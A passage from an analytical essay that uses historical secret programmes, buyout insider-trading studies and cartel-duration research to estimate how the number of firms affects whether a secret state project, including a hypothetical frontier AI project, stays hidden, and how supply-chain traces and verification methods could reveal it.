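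Qwest's case only partly supports the fear that a company which refuses will then talk. The programme stayed hidden for more than four years after the NSA approached the company, and there is no proof that anyone at Qwest exposed it, though someone may have, since the newspaper's unnamed sources knew about its discussions with the NSA. Nacchio said more when he was defending himself against charges of insider trading. He claimed that the NSA had first approached Qwest in February 2001 and that the government had withheld contracts after he refused. Court papers containing the claim became public in 2007.

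The exposure of SHAMROCK may have made such a refusal more likely. Louis Tordella, the NSA's former deputy director, had warned Snider that naming the telegraph companies would discourage others from cooperating. People sued the companies, and Snider writes that lawyers became more involved, though he thinks the relationship between business and intelligence survived. If a company's willingness to help depends on what happened to the last one that did, organisers can't assume that firms will be as discreet or obliging as in an earlier programme.

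### Counting owners or counting sites

Biopreparat, which the Soviet government founded in the early 1970s, would count as one institution if only ownership mattered. It had around forty sites and tens of thousands of employees, some of whom did legitimate medical work. No site could refuse an order or sue the government, and none had shareholders. The secret still got out through a single site when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989.

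Western governments had already suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty against biological weapons, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Pasechnik told them how large the programme was and that a supposedly civilian organisation ran much of it. Britain and the United States kept his account quiet and pressed the Soviet leadership in private, so the public learned of the programme later than the rival governments did.

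The estimated risk depends heavily on what is counted. One exposure in fifteen years is a rate of about 7% a year if it is counted against a single institution, but about 0.2% per site per year if it is counted against forty sites. A single event is a poor basis for either estimate, but someone who applied the first figure to each of forty independent companies would expect the project to be exposed quickly, while someone who applied the second would not.

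The number of owners and the number of sites seem to matter for different kinds of failure. ITT's first refusal and Qwest's refusal were company decisions, and each company made its decision once, however many offices it had. A government that owns everything avoids that risk. Defection and theft depend more on where the knowledge is. Pasechnik could describe the programme because he directed part of it, and Rosenberg could steal a fuze because a factory had finished ones. For those risks, it is better to count the sites where somebody holds enough of the secret to expose it. SHAMROCK had three owners and ten offices, but RCA and ITT staff in Washington believed they were giving telegrams to the FBI, so even an office that took part could not have revealed everything.

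If this is right, merging thirty glassmakers into one state company would remove twenty-nine possible refusals, but would by itself do little about spies.

### War, punishment and ideology

Something other than the number of institutions might explain how long these secrets lasted. War probably helped to keep the fuze secret, as it did the atomic bomb, but SHAMROCK, Crypto AG and Biopreparat all stayed secret for many years without a world war. The Cold War may have partly substituted for one. The telegraph companies said they had acted purely from patriotism, and a retired RCA executive told Snider that the Army's request had been reason enough.

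Fear of punishment may have mattered more to those companies than they admitted. A 1934 law barred their staff from disclosing messages, so executives risked prosecution for taking part and could not reveal the programme without incriminating themselves. They asked for official assurances in 1945, 1947 and 1949, and in 1948 the Defense Department quietly tried to get Congress to change the law. A company that has done something questionable has a reason to keep quiet that a maker of lawful weapons lacks. Penalties for disclosing secrets have worked less well in these cases. The Soviet state could punish people for talking far more severely than the American government could, but Pasechnik escaped punishment by leaving the country.

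Ideology led some people to keep secrets and others to reveal them. Hagelin felt a lifelong loyalty to the United States, and the Swedish mathematician at Crypto AG thought of his work as a mission for Western intelligence, but Rosenberg was just as committed to the Soviet Union. Shared beliefs therefore protect a secret only if the people who know it don't sympathise with those it is kept from, which is easier to arrange with a dozen people than with thousands.

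The number of witting people in each company fits the cases better than any of these explanations. The telegraph companies had perhaps nine witting people between them at any time, Crypto AG had a handful, and both secrets lasted for decades. Many more people understood the fuze or the Soviet weapons, and a rival government learned those secrets sooner. But the first two programmes also needed fewer companies, and their work was easier to hide from the people doing it. Designing and building new weapons usually takes more than three witting people in each firm.

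SHAMROCK is also weak evidence of what would have happened with more companies. Nine people keeping a secret for thirty years makes 270 person-years, and at Grimes's rate the chance that one of them would expose it is about 0.1%. With thirty companies and three witting people in each, the chance would still be only about 1%. But if each company also had an h of 0.1% a year, thirty companies would have had about a 40% chance of keeping the secret for thirty years, compared with about 91% for three. The three companies' silence is compatible with that h and with one close to zero, so it doesn't show whether thirty would have kept quiet too.

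## Evidence from company buyouts and price-fixing cartels

Five secret programmes are too few to measure how much risk each extra firm adds. Company buyouts and price-fixing cartels, in which several firms also share a secret, are more useful because economists have data on hundreds of them.

### Suspicious trading before a buyout

In a private-equity buyout, investment firms buy a publicly traded company, usually with a lot of borrowed money. They normally offer more than the current share price, so anyone who learns of the bid early can profit by buying shares. Many people do learn of bids early. The 2007 bid for the energy company TXU, for example, involved seven investment banks and twelve law firms. That year John Coffee, an expert on securities law, told Bloomberg Markets he thought Wall Street could keep a secret among "under about 10 people".

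*More insiders, more insider trading* (Acharya and Johnson, 2010) tested whether bids with more participants leak more. It studied 178 bids for American public companies between 2000 and 2006, each worth more than $100 million. It counted the equity participants (the buyers) and the debt participants (the lead banks on the target's large shared loans) in each bid. Of the 178 bids, 79 had one buyer, 64 had two and only 35 had more than two.

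Researchers can't see who traded on inside information, so Acharya and Johnson looked for unusual trading. They used three months of daily data to estimate what was normal for each company, then measured how far each of the last five trading days before the bid departed from it. One measure takes the most unusual of the five days, and another adds up all the unusual rises. The largest rise in the share price was more than five standard deviations above normal in nine bids, compared with only one in a five-day period three months earlier.

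They also examined the markets for options, bonds and credit default swaps. An option to buy shares lets an insider make a larger profit from the same money. A buyout usually leaves the target company with much more debt, so its existing bonds tend to lose value, and credit default swaps, which insure lenders against the company failing to pay, become more expensive. The table shows how much the most unusual day's reading rises with each extra participant.

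| Market | Bids | Participants counted | Increase per extra participant, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 178 | Buyers | 0.31 to 0.34 |
| Share trading volume | 178 | Buyers | 0.40 to 0.44 |
| Option trading volume | 83 | Buyers | 0.33 to 0.45 |
| Bond prices (falls) | 34 | Lead banks for the buyout | 0.11 to 0.14 |
| Credit default swap prices | 22 | Lead banks for the buyout | 0.47 to 0.53 |

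Ten of the twelve estimates behind these ranges are statistically significant at the 5% level, and the other two, one for options and one for bonds, fall just short. Going from one buyer to four was associated with an increase of about one standard deviation in the largest daily rise in the share price.

These results measure leaks rather than exposures, so they can't be converted into a value of h, the yearly risk that a firm exposes a project through its own failures. An insider who trades on a bid has good reason to keep it secret, and in about half the bids the largest price movement still came on the day of the announcement.

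### Whether larger deals explain the result

Larger deals tend to have more participants, and they might attract more suspicious trading for other reasons. Targets with more than seven lead banks were typically about seven times as large as those with fewer than four. Deal size had a correlation of 0.36 with the number of buyers and 0.51 with the number of banks.

Acharya and Johnson controlled for the target's size throughout, and the associations mostly held when they added controls for the premium the buyers offered, the target's debt, how much its share price normally moved and how easily investors could trade its shares. Size alone also makes the pattern across markets hard to explain, because large deals have more banks too, yet the number of banks didn't predict suspicious share trading.

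But the question isn't completely settled. Among the 97 targets without traded options, the association between the number of buyers and share trading was no longer statistically significant, although the estimate for trading volume was almost as large as before. The result for credit default swaps is based on 22 bids, nearly all from 2006. None of the controls measures how long the negotiations took, and a bid with four buyers may simply take longer to arrange, which gives people more time to leak.

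A bigger problem for Premise 2, that each institution adds risk beyond the risk from its people, is that the number of firms and the number of people rise together in buyouts. In an earlier draft of their paper, Acharya and Johnson (2009) pointed out that each provider of finance brings dozens of informed people, including lawyers, accountants, clients, friends and family. They treated the number of firms as a rough guide to the number of insiders. Controlling for the target's size removes part of this effect, since larger companies have more directors and advisers, but it doesn't account for the dozens who arrive with each new buyer. The buyouts are therefore good evidence that secrets leak more when organisers bring in more firms along with their people, but they can't show what would happen if the number of people stayed the same. Because so few bids involved more than two buyers, they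 also provide little evidence about going from three firms to thirty.

### Stricter enforcement for larger groups

Having more insiders does not necessarily mean more insider trading. Suppose a regulator investigates whenever trading before a bid exceeds 100,000 shares, and always catches the culprits. If no ordinary investors are trading, two insiders can buy 50,000 shares each without triggering an investigation, and ten can buy 10,000 each, so the total is the same.

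A group of ten insiders might even trade less than a group of two. Suppose insiders can make a total of $1 million before they trigger an investigation, and each one who trades faces an expected penalty of $150,000. Two insiders sharing the profit equally would get $500,000 each, so they would trade. Ten would get only $100,000 each, which is less than the expected penalty, so they would not.

Acharya and Johnson build a mathematical model of this idea, in which the regulator has a limited budget and can't deter everyone. They prove that, under their assumptions, the regulator should tolerate some trading when there is a single insider and none when there are many (more than four, with typical values for trading volume and penalties). One reason is that a larger group has to split the profit, so a strict limit can deter all its members. The other is that an insider who buys more shares makes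 an investigation more likely for everyone but considers only his own risk, so relaxing the limit does more harm when there are more insiders.

Bids with more insiders had more suspicious trading, whereas this policy would have led to less. Acharya and Johnson therefore suggest that enforcement hadn't adapted to larger groups of buyers and banks. They also allow that individual insiders may have lacked the money or the appetite for risk to exploit the whole opportunity themselves.

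Organisers of secret projects can likewise tighten security as they add firms. If they do, comparing projects with few and many firms will understate the danger of adding a firm without extra precautions. But the model depends on a regulator who can watch total trading volume. A government with thirty glassmakers has no comparable measure of how much they are leaking, so it would find the policy harder to copy.

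### How long cartels last

In a price-fixing cartel, rival firms agree on prices or divide up customers instead of competing. They have to hide this from the authorities and their customers, often for years.

In 1991 the economists Bryant and Eckard estimated that an American cartel had a 13 to 17% chance of getting caught in any year. They calculated this from how long 184 cartels had lasted, all of which the Justice Department had successfully prosecuted between 1961 and 1988. If a cartel has the same chance of ending every year, its average duration in years is one divided by that chance, so a 15% chance corresponds to between six and seven years.

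Later estimates are mostly similar. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019), in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, used the same method and got 10.7%. They report that Combe and colleagues had found about 13% for the European Union. Ormosi borrowed a method from ecology, in which researchers mark the animals they catch and count how many appear in the next catch. He applied it to firms that the European Commission had caught more than once, and concluded that the chance mostly varied between 10 and 20% a year from 1985 to 2009. Park and colleagues put the chance that American authorities would both catch and punish a cartel at 9 to 23%. Ivaldi and colleagues got the highest figure, 24%, in a study of more than 200 cartels in developing countries.

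However, as Harrington and Wei (2017) explain in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, Bryant and Eckard's method measures the chance that a cartel ends for any reason, including a collapse that nobody outside hears about, rather than the chance that it gets caught. The chance of discovery could be anywhere from almost zero to the full chance of ending. The table applies their formula to a cartel with a 17% chance of ending each year, assuming that the authorities are as likely to discover a cartel that has just collapsed as an active one.

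| Yearly chance of discovery | Yearly chance of collapse | Share of cartels never discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0% | None |
| 8.5% | 9.3% | 50% |
| 1% | 16.2% | 94% |

In all three rows, the discovered cartels would have lasted about six years on average, so data on their duration can't show which row is right.

In Finland, where cartels were once legal, only about 4% of them ended each year between 1951 and 1990. If illegal American cartels had collapsed on their own at the same rate, about 14% a year would have been discovered. But illegal cartels are probably less stable, because their members can't take each other to court, so the true discovery rate is likely lower.

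If American cartels had about seven members each, the average in a later sample of international ones, the upper limit of a 17% yearly chance of ending works out at no more than about 2.5% per firm per year, even if a member exposed every cartel that ended. That is close to the invented h of 2% in the earlier worked example, but the 2.5% also includes the risk from people, complaints by customers and all the silent collapses. An h of 2% therefore looks high for firms of this kind.

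### When discovered cartels misrepresent the rest

These data leave out the cartels that nobody caught, just as Grimes's leave out the secrets that nobody exposed. Harrington and Wei show that the missing cartels did not necessarily last longer than the ones in the data. If all cartels have the same yearly chances of collapse and discovery, the authorities catch the same fraction of cartels at every age, so the ones they catch last as long, on average, as the ones they miss.

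The discovered cartels become unrepresentative when these chances vary, and the direction depends on which one does:

- If some cartels are much less stable than others, the unstable ones often collapse before anyone notices them. The discovered cartels will then have lasted longer than average.
- If some are much easier to catch than others, the authorities catch those early and often. The discovered cartels will then have lasted less long than average.

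Harrington and Wei estimated the size of the error from 224 American cartels that began between 1960 and 1985. The discovered cartels had lasted 5.8 years on average. They think this figure could overstate the average for all cartels by about 10% or understate it by about 15%. Their estimate depends on their assumptions about how the chances vary, and they present it as an improvement on earlier figures, not a final answer.

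If secret projects behave like cartels, the ones that were discovered may be a fair guide to how long such projects last, but not to how many are never discovered. The analogy is imperfect because a secret project, unlike a cartel that collapses, may end because it has succeeded.

### More members, but no clear effect on duration

There are good reasons to expect larger cartels to end sooner. In *Determinants of International Cartel Duration and the Role of Cartel Organization*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) explain that each member's share of the profit shrinks as the cartel grows, while the reward for cheating does not. In a cartel of ten equal firms, each gets a tenth of the profit, but one that secretly undercuts the others might briefly take most of the market. Harrington and Wei add that a larger cartel has more people who might reveal it.

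Yet the data show no clear effect. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels with two to 35 members. They separated cartels that the authorities broke up from those that died "naturally", through cheating, new competitors or a member's decision to confess. In a draft of the article, each extra member multiplied the yearly risk of being broken up by the authorities by 1.03 and the yearly risk of a natural death by 0.94. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from 1, which would mean no effect. According to the draft, every comparable study had also found no effect from the number of members.

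Industry concentration made no clear difference either. But in half the cases the four largest firms held at least 80% of the market, so there were few fragmented industries to compare. An earlier study by Marquez of 52 international cartels over about a century found that cartels lasted longer in more concentrated industries.

The null result for membership is weaker than it seems. Based on the draft's figures, a rough 95% confidence interval for the change in risk from the authorities runs from 2% lower to 9% higher for each extra member. Compounded over 27 extra firms, this means a cartel of thirty could face anywhere from half to almost ten times the risk of a cartel of three. If every firm added the same independent risk, the larger cartel would face ten times the risk, which is just outside that range.

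Cartels also choose their own members, which could hide an effect of size. Large groups that couldn't trust each other may never have formed a cartel, or may have collapsed before anyone noticed. The large cartels that survive often have outside help. Connor (2011) found that cartels supported by a third party had 15.5 members on average, compared with 4.7 for those with no known third party. Levenstein and Suslow found that a trade association's active involvement cut the risk of a cartel ending on its own by nearly 80%, but made the authorities about two and a half times as likely to break it up, perhaps because associations keep records. A state project always has a central organiser, so it may resemble these cartels in both respects.

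### What members gain by talking

Incentives to confess seem to have mattered more than the number of firms. In 1993 the US Justice Department began offering automatic amnesty to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation started, and applications rose from about one a year to two a month. The European Commission followed in 1996. In Levenstein and Suslow's draft, the yearly risk of both kinds of ending was about four times as high after 1995 as before, although the authorities had also increased enforcement in other ways.

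An amnesty that rewards only the first to confess could also make the number of members matter more. Suppose a firm thinks that each other member has a 5% chance of confessing this year. The chance that another member will confess first is then 5% in a cartel of two and 37% in a cartel of ten, so a firm in the larger cartel has a much stronger reason to confess now.

The French company Rhône-Poulenc shows how calculating a decision to confess can be. After the authorities caught it fixing the price of vitamins, it gave evidence about a second cartel, in the feed additive methionine, but kept quiet about a third, in the chemical methylglucamine. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices, because Monsanto had refused to join, whereas the two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the entire world market.

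Contractors on a secret state project have less to gain from talking than firms in a buyout or cartel do. A glassmaker that exposes the project loses its order and risks prosecution, and it can't make money by secretly undercutting other glassmakers because the government is the only customer. The evidence from buyouts and cartels therefore probably overstates how readily contractors would leak. The difference is smaller for employees. If the glassmaker is publicly traded, an employee who knows about a huge secret order can buy shares before the profits appear, much like an insider in a buyout.

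A project that broke the law would be closer to a cartel, because prosecutors could offer immunity to the first firm that confessed.

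## What heavy use of industrial capacity reveals when nobody talks

Even if every person and firm trusted with a secret project keeps quiet, outsiders may discover it if it uses a large share of industrial capacity, because it leaves traces such as missing supply, new construction and heavy power use. This is the strongest objection to the claim that concentrating a project in fewer firms helps keep it hidden. Using fewer firms reduces the number that could leak, but it doesn't hide a shortage that the whole market can see.

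### Taking 5 units and taking 60

Suppose a single producer makes 100 units of special glass a month and sells ten to each of ten customers. The government has only one firm to trust. If it takes 5 units and the producer spreads the shortfall evenly, each customer gets 9.5 units. If it takes 60, each customer gets 4, or six customers get nothing. The customers will then ask the producer why, look for glass elsewhere and explain to their own customers why orders are late.

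Whether a customer notices a shortfall depends on how much deliveries normally vary. Suppose monthly deliveries follow a normal distribution with a mean of ten units and a standard deviation of one. With no secret project, a customer would still receive 9.5 units or fewer in about 31% of months, so a delivery of that size is no reason for suspicion. The chance of receiving four or fewer would be about one in a billion.

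Someone with a year of delivery figures from all ten customers could detect even the smaller diversion. Those figures would cover 120 deliveries, and the average of 120 deliveries normally varies by about 0.09 units. A steady shortfall of half a unit would therefore stand out, provided that deliveries vary independently and nothing else has changed. A single customer would not have all these figures, but a trade association or a foreign intelligence service might.

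None of this depends on the number of producers. If ten producers made ten units each, the same diversion would cause the same shortage for customers.

### Missing names and a missing sentence

Scientists are a kind of capacity too. The Manhattan Project used only a small share of the American economy, but it must have taken a far larger share of the country's leading nuclear physicists, and nobody could quickly train more. The Soviet Union first noticed the project through its use of these physicists.

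In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed his colleagues to stop publishing results that might help someone build a bomb. He persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold his work on using graphite in a reactor, and another physicist to withhold an article about a plutonium bomb. The US government later made such restrictions systematic. According to Ord, Szilard's campaign of secrecy alerted the Soviets in 1940, as well-known names went missing from the journals. The best-known Soviet warning came two years later, when the physicist Georgy Flyorov, who suspected a Western programme, urged Stalin to start research.

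The reasoning resembles that of the glass customers. One physicist who stops publishing may be ill or busy, but if many leading physicists in the same field stop at about the same time, they probably have a common reason. The Soviets didn't need anyone to break a promise to work this out, and Ord doubts that the Americans had any realistic way to prevent this.

After the war, the Soviets made a similar discovery by comparing two releases of the Smyth Report sentence by sentence. The first release included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the reaction absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Americans had meant to keep this secret and removed the sentence from the second release. Within months, the Soviets had noticed the removal and realised that the problem was important.

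But people can also overlook public evidence. In 1940 an American group published its discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. Soviet scientists made no use of the article until 1943, when espionage drew their attention to plutonium.

### Why wartime shortages aroused little suspicion

The Manhattan Project tied up the American bellows industry, leaving other customers worse off than a 60 percent cut in supply would have. There is no sign that this shortage exposed the project.

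Manufacturers that couldn't get bellows would naturally blame the war. The government had stopped the production of civilian cars and rationed petrol, tyres and sugar, and it was telling factories throughout the country whose orders to fill first. The manufacturers would have been right about the cause, but they wouldn't have known which part of the war effort needed the bellows.

Rationing also made ordinary deliveries much less predictable. If the standard deviation in the glass example rises from one unit to four, a customer would receive four units or fewer in about 7% of months even without a secret project, and so could mistake the same diversion for an ordinary bad month.

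Other war spending hid the project's spending in a similar way. By Ord's figures, the United States spent nearly three times as much on clothing for the war as on the bomb.

A peacetime project would have less of this advantage, or none. The AI boom might provide a weaker version of it, since few people would be surprised by another large data centre or a long wait for chips. But the boom has also given investors, journalists and foreign governments good reasons to study both.

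### What observers could look for in an AI project

Researchers have proposed many ways to find undeclared data centres, so that countries could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates the methods a government can use alone from those that need the other country's permission or specially designed chips. The first group includes satellite images, energy data, customs records and financial records. Inspections, interviews and audits of a developer's documents need permission. The table lists some of this evidence alongside similar methods that governments and researchers already use.

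| Evidence | What it might reveal | Similar methods in use |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Construction, cooling equipment and heat | International nuclear inspectors check states' reports against satellite images |
| Grid data | Heavy power use that hardly changes between day and night | Economists have compared China's energy use with its reported growth |
| Customs records | More imported chips than an area's declared data centres need | US officials check where exported defence equipment ends up |
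| Financial records | Large or unusual purchases of AI hardware | American banks report suspicious transactions to the government |
| Supplier documents | Which customers received a chip company's output | Researchers have used permits and company documents to find data centres |
| Interviews | Staff accounts that contradict each other | Chemical weapons inspectors may interview a facility's staff |

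In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts of power. They compare this to the power use of about 120,000 American homes.

A national project could be far larger. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a cluster that needs 7.4 gigawatts, or 57 times as much. The United States could supply it from the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, but the cluster would take 84% of that. Much of the new power is meant for data centres anyway, so other companies would be in the same position as the glass customers when the government took 60 units. Building more plants would be slow and easy to see, since plants over 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build.

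Scher and Thiergart give their top feasibility rating, "High", to visual satellite images, infrared images, human intelligence (which includes interviews) and financial intelligence, meaning they know of no major technological obstacle. They estimate that governments could start using each method in less than a year. The ratings assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 2001, which they call a very optimistic assumption, and they have low confidence in most of the estimates.

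These ratings also describe how easily governments could start using a method, not how often it would find a secret project. Scher and Thiergart give satellite images the top rating but doubt that the images can distinguish AI data centres from others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious about some of the same methods. It treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to other evidence, and says it is unclear how well interviews work because that depends on how well people lie. Interviews do little good if nobody who knows about the project will talk honestly, so they still partly depend on someone breaking the silence.

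Satellites can find large data centres much more easily than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that observers could detect most sites of about 10,000 H100s, which draw around 10 megawatts, if nobody tried to hide them. The main clue is cooling equipment that would be unusual on an ordinary building of that size. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones. The 10-megawatt estimate comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

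Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding the buildings that house them. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, and chips keep becoming more efficient. At the 1.6-fold yearly improvement they cite, computing that needs 130 megawatts today would need about 50 in two years.

Combining several kinds of evidence should help. If four methods each had a 50% chance of finding a project and worked independently, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. But a small site uses little power, gives off little heat and requires fewer purchases, so the methods will tend to fail together, and the real chance of detection could be much closer to 50%.

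Nuclear weapons programmes give some evidence of how often outsiders discover such projects. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) calculates a rate of 0.11 discoveries a year from 1991 to 2024, or about four in 34 years. Two of the programmes, Iraq's and North Korea's, had begun before 1991. The rate doesn't show how many programmes escaped discovery, and AI could make discovery more or less likely. In one of the paper's scenarios, AI rapidly improves the technologies that help a state develop weapons secretly, while other countries respond with AI-enhanced monitoring and better infrared satellites.

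Private observers can also find traces of a secret project. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how private organisations made a large Chinese programme public using images that anyone could buy. Some analysts suspect that China wanted people to find the missile sites, so this may not be an example of failed secrecy. A rival government that finds a trace may keep the discovery to itself, while a private researcher will probably publish it.

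### When a discovery comes too late

A trace is useful only if somebody understands it in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause their most advanced AI development, with one six months behind the other. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. The trailing country needs 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumes work at the start, but less than six months if it waits two years, because by then it has many more chips.

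If observers take nine months to notice unusual power use, rule out other explanations and convince their government, they would have three months to spare at the start of the pause but would be more than three months late two years into it. Gan's numbers are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts, but they point to a weakness in the glass example. Detecting a diversion of 5 units there takes a year of data, which is too long if the project needs only six months.

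### Dangerous research may need few chips

The objection so far assumes that the project needs a large share of industrial capacity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026, gives a reason to doubt this for AI. It cites a study of the new methods behind two prominent AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The paper reports no known way to find every group of chips that small, and describes secret data centres as the hardest problem in enforcing limits on AI research.

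Eight chips out of the world's millions are a far smaller share than 5 units of glass out of 100. No customer would miss them, and even perfect delivery data would be unlikely to reveal them. For research on that scale, the organisers' opponents would learn almost nothing from the use of industrial capacity, and discovery would depend on people talking, misplaced documents or spies.

However, developing a method is only part of building a powerful system. According to the same paper, people in the industry report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers need bigger tests to find the good ones. Some of the most important methods also bring different benefits at different scales. A project trying to reach the frontier, rather than just invent a promising technique, would therefore need more chips and become easier to detect. It is uncertain how many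 more chips it would need, because nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing power limits AI research.

A small project might also be slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to place nearly all AI chips under joint supervision. Its forecasters estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because the chips are concentrated in huge data centres and chip companies keep customer records. They calculate that a country using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from its AI. If so, a project could avoid leaving obvious traces by staying small, but its people and firms would have to keep silent for much longer.

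Researchers might also leave traces, as the physicists did. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number of people whose work could advance frontier AI, and proposes monitoring what they publish. Monitoring publications would probably reveal less than it did in 1940, because many of these researchers already work for companies that publish little. It would also become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project might then need only chips and not experts.

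### Few firms are easier to watch

Concentration creates a second problem for organisers, because inspectors, journalists and spies can study two firms much more closely than thirty. *How to Catch a GPU* notes, for example, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, that three companies make the fast memory they need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes an essential type of manufacturing machine. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than twenty factories that matter for AI chips. Both sources conclude that this concentration makes production practical to monitor.

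Having few firms to watch helps observers most when a project uses a small share of the industry's capacity. A large project in a fragmented industry involves so many firms that even a random search will probably reach one. Suppose an investigator can watch two firms closely enough to notice anything unusual. In an industry of two equal firms, the investigator can watch both and will find any project that uses either. In an industry of thirty equal firms, a project that takes 60% of capacity uses eighteen, and two firms chosen at random have an 85% chance of including at least one of them. If the project uses only two of the thirty, the chance is 13%.

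But outsiders can watch a firm without understanding what it is doing. Soviet ships watched the Glomar Explorer for weeks without realizing it was raising a submarine. Only three telegraph companies took part in SHAMROCK, few enough that any newspaper should have been able to investigate them, yet the secret lasted thirty years because outsiders had little reason to look and the important work happened indoors.

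It also matters whether the firms side with the inspectors or the government. If a chip company opens its records to inspectors, their job is practical because they have only a few factories to visit. If the company is helping its government hide a project, one factory may be as hard to inspect as thirty. The government's need for the company's help then conflicts directly with the inspectors' need for its records, and the company's choice matters more when production is concentrated in a few firms.

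### When the number of firms matters

The earlier formula for the exposure rate covered people, firms and the links between them. Traces add another term, T, the yearly rate at which outsiders discover the project without any leak. T rises with the share of industrial capacity the project uses and falls when shortages have an innocent explanation, but it does not necessarily change with the number of firms.

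The table uses the earlier project, which has 2,000 witting people and must stay hidden for five years. Each firm's own yearly risk of exposing the project, h, is 0.1%. The values of T are invented.

| T | Survival with 3 firms | Survival with 30 firms | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 83% | 12 |
| 1% a year | 90% | 79% | 11 |
| 10% a year | 57% | 50% | 7 |
| 50% a year | 8% | 7% | 1 |

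If T is 1% a year or less, secrecy depends mainly on whether people talk, and organisers gain a good deal by using fewer firms. If T is 50%, the project will almost certainly come to light within five years, and using three firms instead of thirty improves its chance of staying hidden by only one percentage point. Premise 4 is still true in the last row, since the project with three firms remains slightly easier to hide.

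This complicates the claim about concentration, because a project that uses a larger share of an industry's capacity needs more firms and also leaves more obvious traces. A project that needs 5% of the glass can use two or three firms even if the industry has thirty, so it gains little from concentration. A project that needs 60% would have to use eighteen of the thirty, and would gain much more from having only two firms to trust, but glass buyers would probably notice the shortage first. Concentration should therefore help most with projects between these extremes, and with large projects whose demands outsiders can easily explain, as they could in 1944.

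## Whose silence a secret frontier AI project would need

A frontier AI project, meaning one that tries to match or pass the most capable existing systems, needs chips, buildings, electricity and researchers. One to three companies dominate some layers of this supply chain, while other layers include thousands of institutions. The organisers would not need all of them to keep quiet. Who must do so depends mainly on whether the organisers want to hide the project's existence or only its progress.

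### Counting the institutions

Epoch AI tracks the leading AI chips of five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors. It held a record 72.5% of the wider contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The processors need high-bandwidth memory, which comes from three companies. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* reports that SK hynix had 50% of revenue from this memory in the same quarter, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (figures are rounded).

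Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total. Dozens of smaller cloud companies, other businesses and research organisations own much of the rest. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, so a Chinese project could use most of the country's capacity and still have a small share of the world's.

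Google owns about 25% of the world's AI computing power, and the other four companies own about 46% between them. The smallest of the five therefore has at most about 11.5%, which leaves the four largest with at least about 59.5%. A project that needed 60% could get it from four companies, or five at most.

The companies that develop the best AI systems mostly do not own the chips. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of what five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Together they were using about 6.1 million, or around 30% of the world's capacity. Even if all five joined one project,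 reaching a 60% share would require taking roughly another 30% of the world's capacity from other users, and those users would want to know why they had lost it.

Power supply and local government are far more fragmented. The United States has roughly 3,000 electric utilities and more than 3,000 counties, although a project only has to deal with those where it builds.

| Layer | Who holds most of the capacity | What they would normally see |
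|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Five companies design the leading chips | Who orders how many chips |
| Chip fabrication | One company, TSMC | Orders from the designers |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies | Orders for memory |
| Chip ownership | Five companies, with 71% | Who rents the chips, and how heavily they use them |
| AI development | About five companies | The AI systems and what they can do |
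| Electricity | Thousands of utilities, often one per site | How much power a site wants, and when |
| Construction | Many firms, with several at each site | The building and its equipment |
| Local government | Thousands of counties and towns, one or two per site | Land, water and planning applications |

Only the developers need to see the AI systems. TSMC can make a chip without learning who will use it, and a utility can supply a data centre without learning what runs inside. Most of these institutions could remain suppliers, in the sense used for the glass project.

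### How large a national project would be

The American AI industry already spends on a scale that only governments used to reach. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of GDP at its peak, and the Apollo programme about 0.8%.

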